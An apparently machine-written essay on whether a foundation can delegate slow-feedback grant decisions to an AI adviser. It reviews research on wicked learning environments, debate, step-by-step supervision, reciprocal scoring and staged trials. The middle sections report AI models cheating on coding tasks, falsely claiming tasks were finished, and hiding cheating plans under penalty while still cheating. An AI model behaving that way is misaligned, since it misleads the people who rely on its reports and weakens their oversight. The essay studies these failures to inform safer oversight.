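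The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings like this "wicked". *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it. The learning environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. The paper illustrates the possible mismatches with a manager who hires staff, and each mismatch has a counterpart at the foundation.

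| Mismatch | In hiring | In grant-making |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | Nobody sees how rejected candidates would have performed | Nobody sees what rejected projects would have achieved |
| A changed population | The best candidates stop applying | The best teams start going to another funder |
| Outcomes that the judgement itself changes | Chosen candidates get excellent mentors | Officers give extra help to the projects they like |
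| An irrelevant sign | The manager goes by physical appearance | Officers go by the quality of the writing |

Suppose the officers label half of their funded projects "promising" by pure guesswork, then give those teams more of their time. The extra help raises their success rate from 50% to 60%. Because the projects labelled promising succeed more often than the rest, the officers will conclude that they can recognise a good project, and more years of data would only make them more confident.

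Under this definition, luck slows learning, which more cases can remedy, but it doesn't make grant-making wicked. Delay isn't itself a mismatch, although it gives the applicant population time to change. To correct a systematic mismatch, the foundation would have to change what its officers see, because more cases wouldn't help.

Hogarth and colleagues recommend building kind environments on purpose. In their earlier experiments, people who watched a long series of simulated outcomes then judged probabilities quite accurately on problems that people usually get wrong. The foundation could similarly have new officers forecast the results of its 800 old projects and show them the actual result after each forecast. At 20 files a day, an officer would get twenty years of feedback in eight weeks, although the files would still not include rejected applications.

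### A beer company with slow deliveries

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) tested how well people manage a system whose responses are delayed. He used a board game from MIT in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to their customer and order more from their supplier, and the factory brews its own. New beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A player pays $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1.00 for each case owed to a customer. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

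The public buys four cases a week until week 5, then eight cases a week for the rest of the game, which lasts about 36 weeks.

Sterman collected records from 48 games and analysed the 11 with accurate enough accounts. The 44 players were students and business executives. Sterman also simulated a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. The players' costs averaged ten times those of the rule. They ran out of beer, ordered far too much and then couldn't get rid of the excess. Orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight.

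The main reason was that players forgot about beer they had already ordered. Sterman estimated from their decisions that they took account of only 34% of it on average, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds. One factory manager ordered two-thirds of the shortfall every week and ignored earlier orders entirely. With a three-week delay, someone who does this orders twice the shortfall (3 × ⅔) before the first delivery arrives. That factory's stock later reached 69 cases.

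After the game, Sterman asked players to graph what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and many were shocked by the real figures. They blamed customers for their losses and thought better demand forecasts would have helped, but their own ordering had caused the losses.

The players played only one game, so the experiment doesn't show that practice is useless. They were also running a business, whereas the officers judge someone else's advice. But the players misunderstood the effects of their orders even though they saw them within minutes, and an officer has to wait two years.

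Sterman also replaced each player with a formula fitted to that player's own orders. Costs fell by about 5%, because the formulas were steadier than the people. Goldberg found the same benefit in models of clinicians, but here it is tiny compared with the tenfold excess. A formula fitted to a player who forgets earlier orders will also leave them out. If the officers misunderstand delay in a similar way, an adviser that imitates them will probably repeat their mistakes.

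### Training an AI system to win approval

Training the adviser to imitate the officers at least keeps it close to what they would have done themselves. Training it to win their approval rewards it for finding whatever they will accept, including mistakes they have never seen before.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing its own aims. They argue that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if every agent was honest.

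Human judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise tasks, which also lack clear criteria. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though they can't say exactly what makes it show one. They are much worse at judging what a set of experiments implies about a system nobody has built yet. Forecasting whether a project will succeed also seems hard to supervise, given how badly expert reviewers predicted which research ideas would work.

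#### Errors that reviewers miss

Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss. Suppose 100 of the adviser's recommendations contain one error each. Eighty of the errors are obvious, and the officers catch 95% of them. The other 20 are subtle, and the officers catch 10% of them. If training eliminates the same share of each kind that the officers catch, 4 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain.

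| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 4 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors the officers catch | 78 | 5.6 |
| Errors they miss | 22 | 16.4 |

The adviser has improved, but by much less than the officers would think. They find 93% fewer errors, but the number they miss has fallen by only a quarter. This calculation leaves out the possibility that training also teaches the adviser to turn obvious errors into subtle ones, which would make the result worse.

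An AI system's errors may also differ from those reviewers know from human work. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the system being tested can see what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents can also produce far more work than people can check carefully.

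#### A thousand copies of one opinion

People can also go wrong when they combine several pieces of AI work. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest a system is safe. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may be worth little more than one paper if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, even when no individual paper contains a visible error.

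The size of this effect is easy to calculate for forecasts. Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent forecasts would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are as informative as just under two. Copies of one model share their training data and weights, so the foundation would learn little by asking more copies. Human reviewers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the correlation to be higher among AI systems than among humans, but they don't measure it.

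#### How much of this applies to grants

The argument is mostly theoretical, though the paper cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. These figures show that models sometimes create a false appearance of success, but they cover only cases the developers caught, so they don't measure how many errors people miss. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and they expect this to change as agents take on harder work.

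Most of the argument also applies outside AI safety. An AI grant adviser trained on approval would also keep the errors its reviewers miss, make some unfamiliar ones, have the same faults as its copies and produce more pages than the grant officers could read carefully. Experiments with AI models as judges have already shown similar overoptimisation.

The foundation's mistakes would do less harm than the ones Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. They say that science usually corrects its mistakes because later experiments expose them, but that a mistaken safety assessment could lead someone to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. A bad grant wastes money, and the foundation finds out two years later. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about arguments too strange for any person to follow, but that worry concerns systems far beyond human ability, and a recommendation on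 soil erosion is unlikely to need such an argument.

### Judging each step

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun proposed that people supervise an AI system's reasoning instead of its results. This is attractive when outcomes are delayed, because the reasoning is available immediately.

Suppose the adviser estimates a project's chance of success in four steps. It puts the chance that the team will hire everyone it needs at 90%, the chance that the new planting method will work at 60%, and the chance that farmers will adopt it at 70%. It then multiplies these to get 38%. An officer scores each step, and training makes highly scored steps more likely.

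The officer can check the 90% against the foundation's records and the multiplication with a calculator. If the adviser cites an earlier trial, the officer can look up whether it took place and what it found. Errors in any of these might go unnoticed in a long recommendation that ends in a reasonable-sounding number.

The 60% and the 70% are still forecasts, and splitting up the problem hasn't given the officer a way to check them. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about safety research, where one step might be deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. They think dividing up a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true.

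Combining the parts requires judgement too. An officer could approve all three probabilities and the multiplication and still approve the wrong answer, because farmers are more likely to adopt a method that works. If 90% of farmers would adopt a method that works and 40% would adopt one that doesn't, overall adoption is still 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. But the project's chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 49%, not the 38% obtained by using the overall adoption rate.

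Later experiments give this approach mixed support. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed several of them in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Farquhar and colleagues showed that "myopic" training, which rewards a model for each step and ignores later rewards, can reduce cheating. This makes sense, because a model trained this way gains nothing from an early trick that is rewarded only at the end.

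Other work on the list suggests that the steps a model writes down may not be the ones it followed to reach its answer. Researchers who examined a model's internal workings found a case in which it had started from an answer and worked backwards to a justification. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat made it stop writing them down, but it kept cheating. An officer who marks down recommendations that mention an applicant's fame might get an adviser that still favours famous applicants but no longer says so.

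In the simulated wholesale business, by contrast, models often wrote a correct diagnosis and then failed to act on it. The officer therefore has to check both each step and whether the final recommendation follows from them.

### Debate before a human judge

A single reviewer may not know where to look for a mistake. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each system is trained to win, which rewards it for pointing out the other's errors.

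Debate can greatly reduce the amount of checking. Suppose a recommendation depends on three claims, each of those depends on three more, and so on for five levels. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 3⁵ = 243 checks. In a debate, the opposing system attacks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows a single path and checks only the claim at the end. If a skilled opponent can't find a weak claim, that is some evidence that there isn't one.

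If the decision is about a grant, the opponent might object that the team has never run a field trial. The adviser then produces a report of one, and the judge reads it. This works well for disputes that end in something the judge can check today, such as a document, a quotation or a calculation.

Debate between two AI systems works less well when the dispute ends in a question like "Does one successful trial in a wetter climate make success likely here?" Even if both systems have said everything they know, the judge still has to make the same kind of forecast as before the debate, and may simply prefer the system that argues better.

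Reducing 243 checks to one also assumes that the whole argument fails if one claim does. This is true of a proof, but a forecast usually rests on many pieces of evidence, each of which changes the probability a little. Refuting one piece might lower a 60% forecast to 58%. Bowkis and colleagues therefore doubt that existing forms of debate can handle large bodies of related, uncertain evidence. In May 2026 they wrote that it was unclear whether debate or similar methods would work for hard-to-supervise research, and that progress on training AI for such tasks was minimal. Irving, who is not hostile to debate, is one of the paper's four authors.

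Carlsmith expects debate to have limits. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even after hearing AI systems argue about it. But Carlsmith thinks AI research at the level of the best human experts should be much easier to supervise than research far beyond that level.

Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers. In a design that Carlsmith describes, one system argues for the true answer and another for a false one, and the researchers check whether a judge who doesn't know the answer chooses correctly. The foundation could run such a test on its old files. Suppose officers who read only the application predict the result correctly 60% of the time, and the foundation wants to detect a rise to 70% among officers who also hear a debate. It would need about 350 projects in each group, by the same calculation as for the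 two grant policies, so its 800 files would be just enough.

As in any backtest, the debaters must not know how the projects turned out. Otherwise the experiment would measure whether debate can pass on knowledge of a project's outcome, which nobody has when evaluating a new grant.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score a forecast before the outcome is known, or even if it never will be. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person tries to predict the median forecast of the other group. If f is a person's forecast and m is the other group's median, the penalty is

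(f − m)².

This formula doesn't include the true answer. The method relies on each person believing that the others are capable and trying to be right. Someone who believes this can best predict what the others will say by making their own best guess at the truth.

Karger and colleagues admit that rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can go wrong. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize if all three agree. They could all do careful research and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all answer 0. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the research, the others have to do it too if they want to win. The organisers should therefore choose forecasters with good records, keep the teams anonymous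 and have people explain their reasoning.

#### A test with known answers

To test whether the method reduces accuracy, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win money for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, a second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

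| Group | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Prize for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prize for matching what happened | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The two groups with accuracy prizes did about equally well, and both beat the lottery group. On another measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought plausible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. Reciprocal scoring seems to make people try about as hard as they would if scored against a real outcome. All the questions resolved within four weeks, so the experiment did not test accuracy over two years.

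#### Agreement on the wrong number

Reciprocal scoring is attractive mainly because it can score forecasts of a decision's effects. Even after two years, the foundation can't observe what a funded project would have achieved without the grant, so it can't check an estimate of the grant's effect against observed outcomes. Reciprocal scoring can still reward a careful estimate.

In August 2020 Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records to estimate how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under current policies and under each of 13 alternatives, such as a national mask mandate. The two teams' rankings of the alternatives by estimated lives saved were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

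But the forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, while nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The 2020 forecast was in line with other projections of the time, so the forecasters weren't unusually careless. They all made the same mistake, which a score based on agreement can't penalise.

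Nobody can check the ranking of policies so directly. Karger and colleagues compared it with later research. The forecasters had rated a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people as having little effect, and the later research supported this. They had also rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. The orders in those studies were often less strict than the one the forecasters considered, so the comparison is only a rough check.

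A developer could train the foundation's adviser in this way by scoring its forecasts against those of an independent panel of experts. If the panel expects a 62% success rate and the true chance is 50%, an adviser that forecasts 62% gets a perfect score, while one that forecasts 50% gets a penalty of (0.50 − 0.62)² = 0.0144. Because of that penalty, further training would move an accurate adviser towards the panel's mistake.

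Replacing the panel with copies of the adviser would be worse. The copies would tend to give the same quick answer even without communicating, so they could score very well without doing any research. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends using reciprocal scores to supplement ordinary measures of accuracy, which seems sensible for the foundation too.

### Using testable research to improve the rest

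These methods all depend on human judgement at some point, so it would help to know when that judgement fails. Carlsmith proposes using AI to find out.

Carlsmith starts by distinguishing research that people can test by experiment or mathematical proof from "conceptual" research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He classifies work by how people can check it when they need to rely on it. A forecast therefore counts as conceptual even though people will eventually learn whether it was right. By this standard, so does most of what matters in a grant recommendation.

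People have a good record of evaluating experimental science and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith therefore expects AI to become trustworthy at experimental research first. Developers could then use large amounts of automated experimental work to improve how people check conceptual research.

Some of these experiments would test the checking methods. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether debate or step-by-step checking helps those people find the mistakes. They could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to arrive at the same results. For forecasting, they could use events that happened after the model's training data ended.

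Other experiments would study how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers could train a model on level 1 and check whether it does well at level 2. If it does, that is some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 will do well at level 3.

The foundation could make a similar comparison between short and long projects. It could train an adviser on projects that finish within three months, test it on projects that take a year, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on two-year grants. The foundation could check in the same way whether officers who judge short projects well are also good at judging longer ones.

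Bowkis and colleagues support several of these experiments, but they doubt that a system's success on tasks people can check will show how it behaves on tasks people can't check. Someone has to decide whether level 3 is enough like level 2 for the pattern to continue, and that decision is also hard to supervise. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests perfectly. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the model may still be bad at designing a better one.

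Bowkis and colleagues also question how cleanly testable research can be separated from the rest. An agent that runs a routine experiment still chooses what to look for, how to interpret unclear results and what to report. A person may approve each choice and still miss a bias that affects hundreds of experiments. Carlsmith accepts part of this, since combining many results into an overall judgement of safety is partly conceptual work. They disagree about how much conceptual work people must do before AI can safely help with it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough themselves, while Bowkis and colleagues first want better methods for supervising such work.

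Carlsmith also points out that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, because they want AI to design products and plan business strategy. Those tasks are also hard to judge in advance, so a method that worked for them might work for grants.

If an adviser does well on three-month and one-year projects, the foundation can eventually use the results of its two-year grants to check whether the pattern continued. For a grant meant to start a new field of research, the same check might take thirty years.

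## Deciding what to delegate when outcomes arrive late

The foundation has to award its 2027 grants before anyone can prove that either its AI adviser or its officers choose well, because outcomes take two years to arrive. So it has to judge from the evidence available now whether the officers, the adviser or some combination of the two is likely to choose best.

Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School argues that AI should be compared with human experts, who are the realistic alternative, rather than with the perfect reasoner that critics often use. He makes this argument in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate among management scholars in the journal *Strategy Science*. Experts make many mistakes. In a dental study that Lakhani describes, experienced dentists missed about 49% of real cases and had a false-positive rate of about 31%.

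Most funders don't know their own officers' error rates. The foundation could estimate them by having newly hired officers forecast the results in its 800 old files, alongside a model whose training data end before those results were known. That many files would be enough to detect a large difference in accuracy between the officers and the model, but not a small one.

### The case for delegating

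An AI adviser can read far more than an officer can. If 1,000 teams apply and each application takes three hours to read carefully, the officers need 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person, so they will skim most applications. An adviser could read every one closely and compare it with all 800 old files. It would also be more consistent, and consistency is the main reason simple statistical rules so often beat experts.

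Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan, who led the Kickstarter study, adds that a wide search can make up for rough judgement. Chess programs choose good moves by applying a fairly crude evaluation to enormous numbers of positions. But chess programmers can play thousands of games to test whether the evaluation is good enough. With grants, a wide search using a flawed judge's scores may select the proposals that the judge overrates most.

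Waiting for proof also means forgoing any benefit the adviser would bring. If it would raise the success rate from 50% to 55%, the foundation would have 2 fewer successes among its 40 projects each year it waits, or 20 fewer over ten years. It would also gain no evidence about the adviser's choices in that time. The usual standard of statistical proof treats the old method as the default, which makes sense if switching is dangerous. If the foundation can switch back next year, it is reasonable to use whichever method is more likely to be better.

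### What a mistaken adviser would cost

The foundation will commit 80 grants, in 2027 and 2028, before the first outcomes return. If the adviser wrongly approves an extra 5%, beyond the mistakes the officers would have made, the cost is

80 × 0.05 = 4 bad grants.

A foundation can survive that. But if 50 foundations of the same size use the same model, the total is 200 bad grants, all of one kind. They might all be well-written proposals for a planting method that doesn't work. In general, the number of bad decisions made before the first feedback is

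decisions per year × years of delay × extra error rate × number of users.

Fifty foundations using fifty different advisers, each with its own 5% error rate, would also make 200 bad grants, but the errors would be spread over many fields. A shared model also makes the total much less predictable. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of a fault that makes 10% of its grants bad, so the average is still 4 bad grants per foundation. With fifty independent models, the total would typically be within about 28 of 200. With one shared model, it would be either 0 or 400.

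One advantage of sharing a model is that its faults are easier to detect. If each bad grant displaces one that would have succeeded, the success rate falls by 5 points, and a single foundation would need 39 years of grants to detect that drop reliably. Fifty foundations together make 2,000 grants a year. If they pooled their records and had enough comparable grants from before, they could detect the drop from the first year's outcomes, but by the time those arrived they would already have made the 200 bad grants.

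Mistaken rejections become harder to detect when funders use the same model, because they come to light only if another funder backs the project. Suppose a good but unusual project has a 10% chance of persuading any one funder, and it applies to five. If the funders judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. If all five use the same model, the chance stays at about 10%.

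Evidence from venture capital suggests that unusual projects would suffer most. Teppo Felin of the University of Utah cites Bonelli's 2025 study of investors who adopted machine learning and other predictive tools. They got better at predicting outcomes that followed past patterns, but they invested more in companies resembling earlier successes and less in the unusual ventures that occasionally succeed spectacularly. The study is more relevant to grants than most experiments with AI advice because the outcomes were real and took a long time to arrive. However, the tools weren't chatbots, and a current language model might behave differently.

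The officers may also lose the skill they need to check the adviser. Forethought worries that people who rely on AI tools will gradually get worse at critical reasoning. It gives no measurements, but the effect is plausible here, because an officer who has spent years approving recommendations has had little practice at forming an opinion from the application alone. The foundation might not notice until it needs someone to work out why its grants are failing.

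### Seven models with similar advice

Using different models could help funders avoid shared errors, but only if the models give different advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested this in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*. They asked seven leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to choose between two options in each of seven common business dilemmas. These included whether a company should make a distinctive product or compete on price, and whether it should use technology to replace its workers or to help them.

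Each model answered each question 50 times. On most questions nearly all the models leaned the same way, favouring distinctive products, long-term performance and helping workers. They differed substantially only on whether to look for new markets or get more out of existing ones.

The researchers then tried to change ChatGPT's answers in more than 15,000 trials by rewording the question, asking for pros and cons, or promising a reward. On distinctive products and helping workers, no change in wording moved the share of usual answers by even 2%. On the other five questions, the share rose or fell by 22% on average. Most of that came from the order of the options, and reversing it made the usual answer 19% less likely.

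Describing the company didn't help much either. In about 15,000 more trials, the researchers told ChatGPT that it was advising a bank, a technology start-up, a non-profit or another organisation, with varying amounts of detail. The share of typical answers changed by only 11% on average. When ChatGPT didn't have to choose, it often recommended doing both. But the two options may need conflicting skills, and a company that tries both may do neither well.

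Romasanta and colleagues think the models repeat whatever sounds good in modern business writing. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the same special issue as the *Strategy Science* debate, similarly argues that training makes a model favour the ideas that appear most often in its data. Language models have since made major breakthroughs in mathematics, so the paper was wrong to conclude that scientific breakthroughs are out of reach for them. But the bias towards popular answers may be harder to correct in strategy, because nobody can check an unusual strategy quickly, as a mathematician can check an unusual proof.

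The researchers had no outcomes to compare the advice with, so the study doesn't show that it was bad. The popular option may often be the better one, and human consultants might favor it too. The more worrying result is that the order of two options affected ChatGPT more than a description of the company did. A foundation that asks several models about a grant should not treat their agreement as several independent opinions. Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to find more options and to make the strongest case for the unfashionable one.

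### Can researchers make strategy testable?

The scholars in the *Strategy Science* debate disagree most about whether anyone can build a good test of strategic advice. Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy if researchers make its results verifiable. He proposes benchmarks such as predicting how share prices will react to a company's announcement or how a new product will sell. He also proposes having experts compare AI plans with human ones, and testing abilities such as causal reasoning. In one of his earlier studies, experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up programme.

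These tests would allow quick training, but they all measure proxies. The investors were judging plans that nobody had carried out, and research ideas that looked good on paper have turned out worse than expected. A share price reacts within minutes to what other people think of a decision, but their opinion may not match how the decision turns out.

Felin argues that AI can't do strategy at all, because it learns what usually happened across many cases, whereas a strategist needs a new theory of what one particular company could do. He imagines a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, whose answers would have contradicted Galileo's theory. Lakhani replies that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, as when the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier work on flight.

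AI systems now forecast events over weeks or months about as well as the best human forecasters, so Felin goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing useful about the future from a model beyond how people already talk about it. There is better evidence, including the venture capital study, for the narrower argument that AI advice will undervalue unusual ventures.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, takes a position between them. A model might learn reliable signs of success from past cases for routine decisions such as marketing campaigns, but it isn't clear what correct training examples would look like for decisions that depend on doing something new. She also points out that organisations often work out what they want while planning, so people need to stay involved enough to check whether a plan still reflects their aims. For example, soil researchers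 and the foundation's trustees may disagree about whether a failed project that trained ten scientists was a success, and a better forecast won't resolve that disagreement.

Two other participants focus less on accuracy than on people's role. Mari Sako of Oxford argues that people have to decide which problem to solve before AI can search for solutions. She also says that whether AI *should* make strategy is a separate question from whether it can. Aaron Chatterji of Duke, who was also OpenAI's chief economist, expects AI to take over many of a strategist's tasks but thinks a person will still have to answer for the result.

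Csaszar recommends using AI where feedback is quick and outcomes are verifiable, and keeping human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. But people also need quick, clear feedback to develop good judgment. The argument for human control of slow decisions therefore depends more on people's accountability and their right to choose their own aims than on any advantage in accuracy.

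### Five questions for sorting decisions

A foundation doesn't need one rule for all its decisions. It can use five questions to tell which ones are safe to delegate. The table applies the questions to the wording of reminders to grantees whose reports are late, the annual round of 40 grants, and a proposal to release an engineered insect that would spread through the wild and suppress a crop pest.

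| Question | Wording a reminder | Awarding 40 grants | Releasing the insect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the delay? | Two weeks | Two years | Possibly decades |
| How many similar cases are there? | About 320 reports a year | 40 a year | Almost none |
| Can the foundation reverse the decision? | Yes, the following week | Partly, by withholding later payments | No, because the insects breed |
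| Would others make the same error? | Perhaps, but it would do little harm | Yes, if they use the same model | Yes, if other countries take the same advice |
| Can it learn what the rejected option would have done? | Yes, by sending two versions at random | Rarely, unless it awards some grants by lottery | Only roughly, from places the insects don't reach |

The foundation can let an AI system handle all the reminders. With 320 reports a year and a two-week delay, about 12 reminders have no result yet at any time. An extra error rate of 5% would add, on average, less than one bad reminder before the first feedback arrives.

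The answers for the grants are mixed, but none of them rules out using the adviser. The long delay is a reason to start keeping records early. Shared errors are a reason to find out which models other funders use, and the lack of results from rejected applicants is a reason to award a few grants by lottery.

The exposure sum doesn't help decide whether to release the insect, because it counts mistakes but not the harm each one does. One decision with an extra error rate of 5% gives only 0.05 bad decisions. But suppose a successful release is worth 100 units and an ecological disaster would mean a loss of 10,000. At a 0.5% risk of disaster, the expected value is 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = +49.5. At a 5% risk, it is −405. The decision depends on whether the risk is nearer 0.5% or 5%, and the adviser's record on ordinary grants doesn't show whether it can distinguish the two. Ruling out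 a 5% risk with 95% confidence would take 59 comparable releases in a row without a disaster.

People have no track record with such a release either, and the pest keeps destroying crops while the foundation waits. But a release is irreversible, and the foundation can still choose it next year. An AI system could help by looking for overlooked dangers and designing cage experiments, but people who answer to the affected farmers and countries should make the decision.

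### Between full delegation and none

For decisions like the annual grants, the foundation can use the adviser without giving it complete control. The main options, which can be combined, are to treat its recommendations as advice only, release money in stages, run small trials alongside the old method, and record forecasts before anyone acts.

#### Advice only

In the simplest arrangement, the adviser recommends and an officer decides. This protects the foundation only if officers notice bad advice, and experiments on detecting bad advice have had discouraging results.

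James Evans of the University of Chicago describes experiments that he and colleagues published in 2025. When people received a single, credible-sounding AI recommendation, they tended to accept it with little thought. They felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. They did much better, though they felt less confident, when the AI openly argued for or against their initial opinion. When they saw one AI argue for that opinion and another argue against it, they were more accurate and better at judging how much to trust themselves.

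Lakhani describes a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did 40% better than those without it on tasks within the model's abilities, but 20% worse on tasks beyond them. A good tool can make people's work worse when they don't notice where its abilities end. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models have become much more capable since then. An officer using a current model would see fewer mistakes, which could make the remaining ones harder to notice.

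Researchers could check the answers in these experiments soon afterwards. An officer reviewing a grant can't check a forecast that soon, so bad forecasts are probably harder to catch. Officers may also overrule good advice, so whether their review is worthwhile depends on how often they do that and how often they catch bad forecasts.

Suppose 4 of the adviser's 80 recommendations are certain to fail, and the other 76 each have a 60% chance of success. Whenever an officer overrules the adviser, the foundation instead funds an ordinary project with a 50% chance of success. If the officers catch 2 of the 4 bad recommendations, they gain an average of 2 × 0.5 = 1 success. If they also overrule 5% of the other 76, they lose 3.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.4. The net gain is about 0.6 successes over two years. If they catch only 1 bad recommendation, it falls to about 0.1, which would hardly justify their time.

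Evans's results suggest an easy improvement. Each officer could write down an opinion before seeing the adviser's, and the adviser could then present the best case against the officer's view. The officer would probably feel less sure, but in the experiments lower confidence was associated with better decisions.

#### Staged commitment

The foundation can also pay for projects in stages and decide in advance what each must achieve to get more money. Suppose it pays $25,000 of a $100,000 grant at the start and the rest after six months if the team is complete. As in the earlier example, half the teams are complete by then, and 70% of those projects succeed, compared with 30% of the others.

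If the foundation pays every grant in full, it spends $4 million on 40 projects and gets 20 successes. With staged payments, the average project costs $62,500, so the same money starts 64 projects. Of these, 32 receive the full amount and about 22 succeed. Staged payments therefore produce about two more successes, if the 24 extra projects are as good as the first 40 and a first payment of $25,000 is enough to start hiring.

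The foundation should set the indicator before it releases the money. Otherwise, officers will be tempted to accept excuses for projects they like and can add requirements for those they dislike. But teams that know the rule may hire anyone available to meet it. To check whether the indicator still works, the foundation should also fund a few incomplete teams, chosen by lottery.

Staging works much less well when most of the cost or danger comes at the start. The foundation could pay for the insect project in stages up to the release, but the release itself cannot be done partially.

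#### Parallel small trials

One foundation makes too few grants to test an AI adviser quickly, but several could run a trial together. Suppose 50 foundations each set aside a random tenth of their applications every year and let the AI choose 4 grants from them, while foundation officers choose 36 from the rest as usual. That gives 200 grants a year chosen by the AI and 1,800 chosen by officers for comparison.

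The trial would need about 210 AI-chosen grants, just over one year's worth, to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 860, or between four and five years' worth, and the last outcomes would arrive two years after the last grants. In the two rounds before the first outcomes arrive, an extra error rate of 5% would cause 20 bad grants across all the foundations, instead of 200.

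The foundations would have to agree on what counts as success and which model to test, then keep using that model for several years while better ones appeared. The large effect is therefore a more realistic target than the small one. If they tested five models, each would have only 40 grants a year, so they would learn less about each model but be less exposed to any one model's faults.

#### Recorded forecasts

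The safest way to build a track record is to have both the officers and the adviser record a probability for every shortlisted application before the foundation decides, because this puts no grants at risk. The record can also include rejected applicants, some of whom will get funding elsewhere and produce results to compare with the forecasts.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a proposal for AI tools that help people plan, notes that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. It suggests using the parts of a scenario that resolve early to judge how far to trust the rest. A good forecasting tool might also warn users when they ask about a subject on which its record is weak.

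The foundation could ask ten short-range questions about each project, such as whether the team will have data within a year. Each round would then produce 400 resolved forecasts, but a project in trouble tends to miss several targets together. If errors within a project have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 forecasts provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. They would also test only whether the adviser can predict early progress, which may differ from final success.

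Forethought recommends starting now on data that takes a long time to collect, because more AI labour later may not speed up the collection. Forecasts the foundation records in 2027 can be scored against outcomes in 2029. If it doesn't start until 2029 because the adviser doesn't yet seem important enough, it will have nothing to score until 2031.

### Trust that arrives before the evidence

Two pressures could lead funders to give up these precautions. Forethought warns that human judgement will become relatively more expensive as AI takes over the development of new tools. Suppose building an adviser takes 1,000 hours of engineering and 100 hours of expert evaluation, at the same hourly cost. Evaluation is about 9% of the total. If automation cuts engineering costs by 99%, that share rises to about 91%, although evaluation costs no more than before. A developer who wants to save money or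 release a new version every month will try to cut expert evaluation first.

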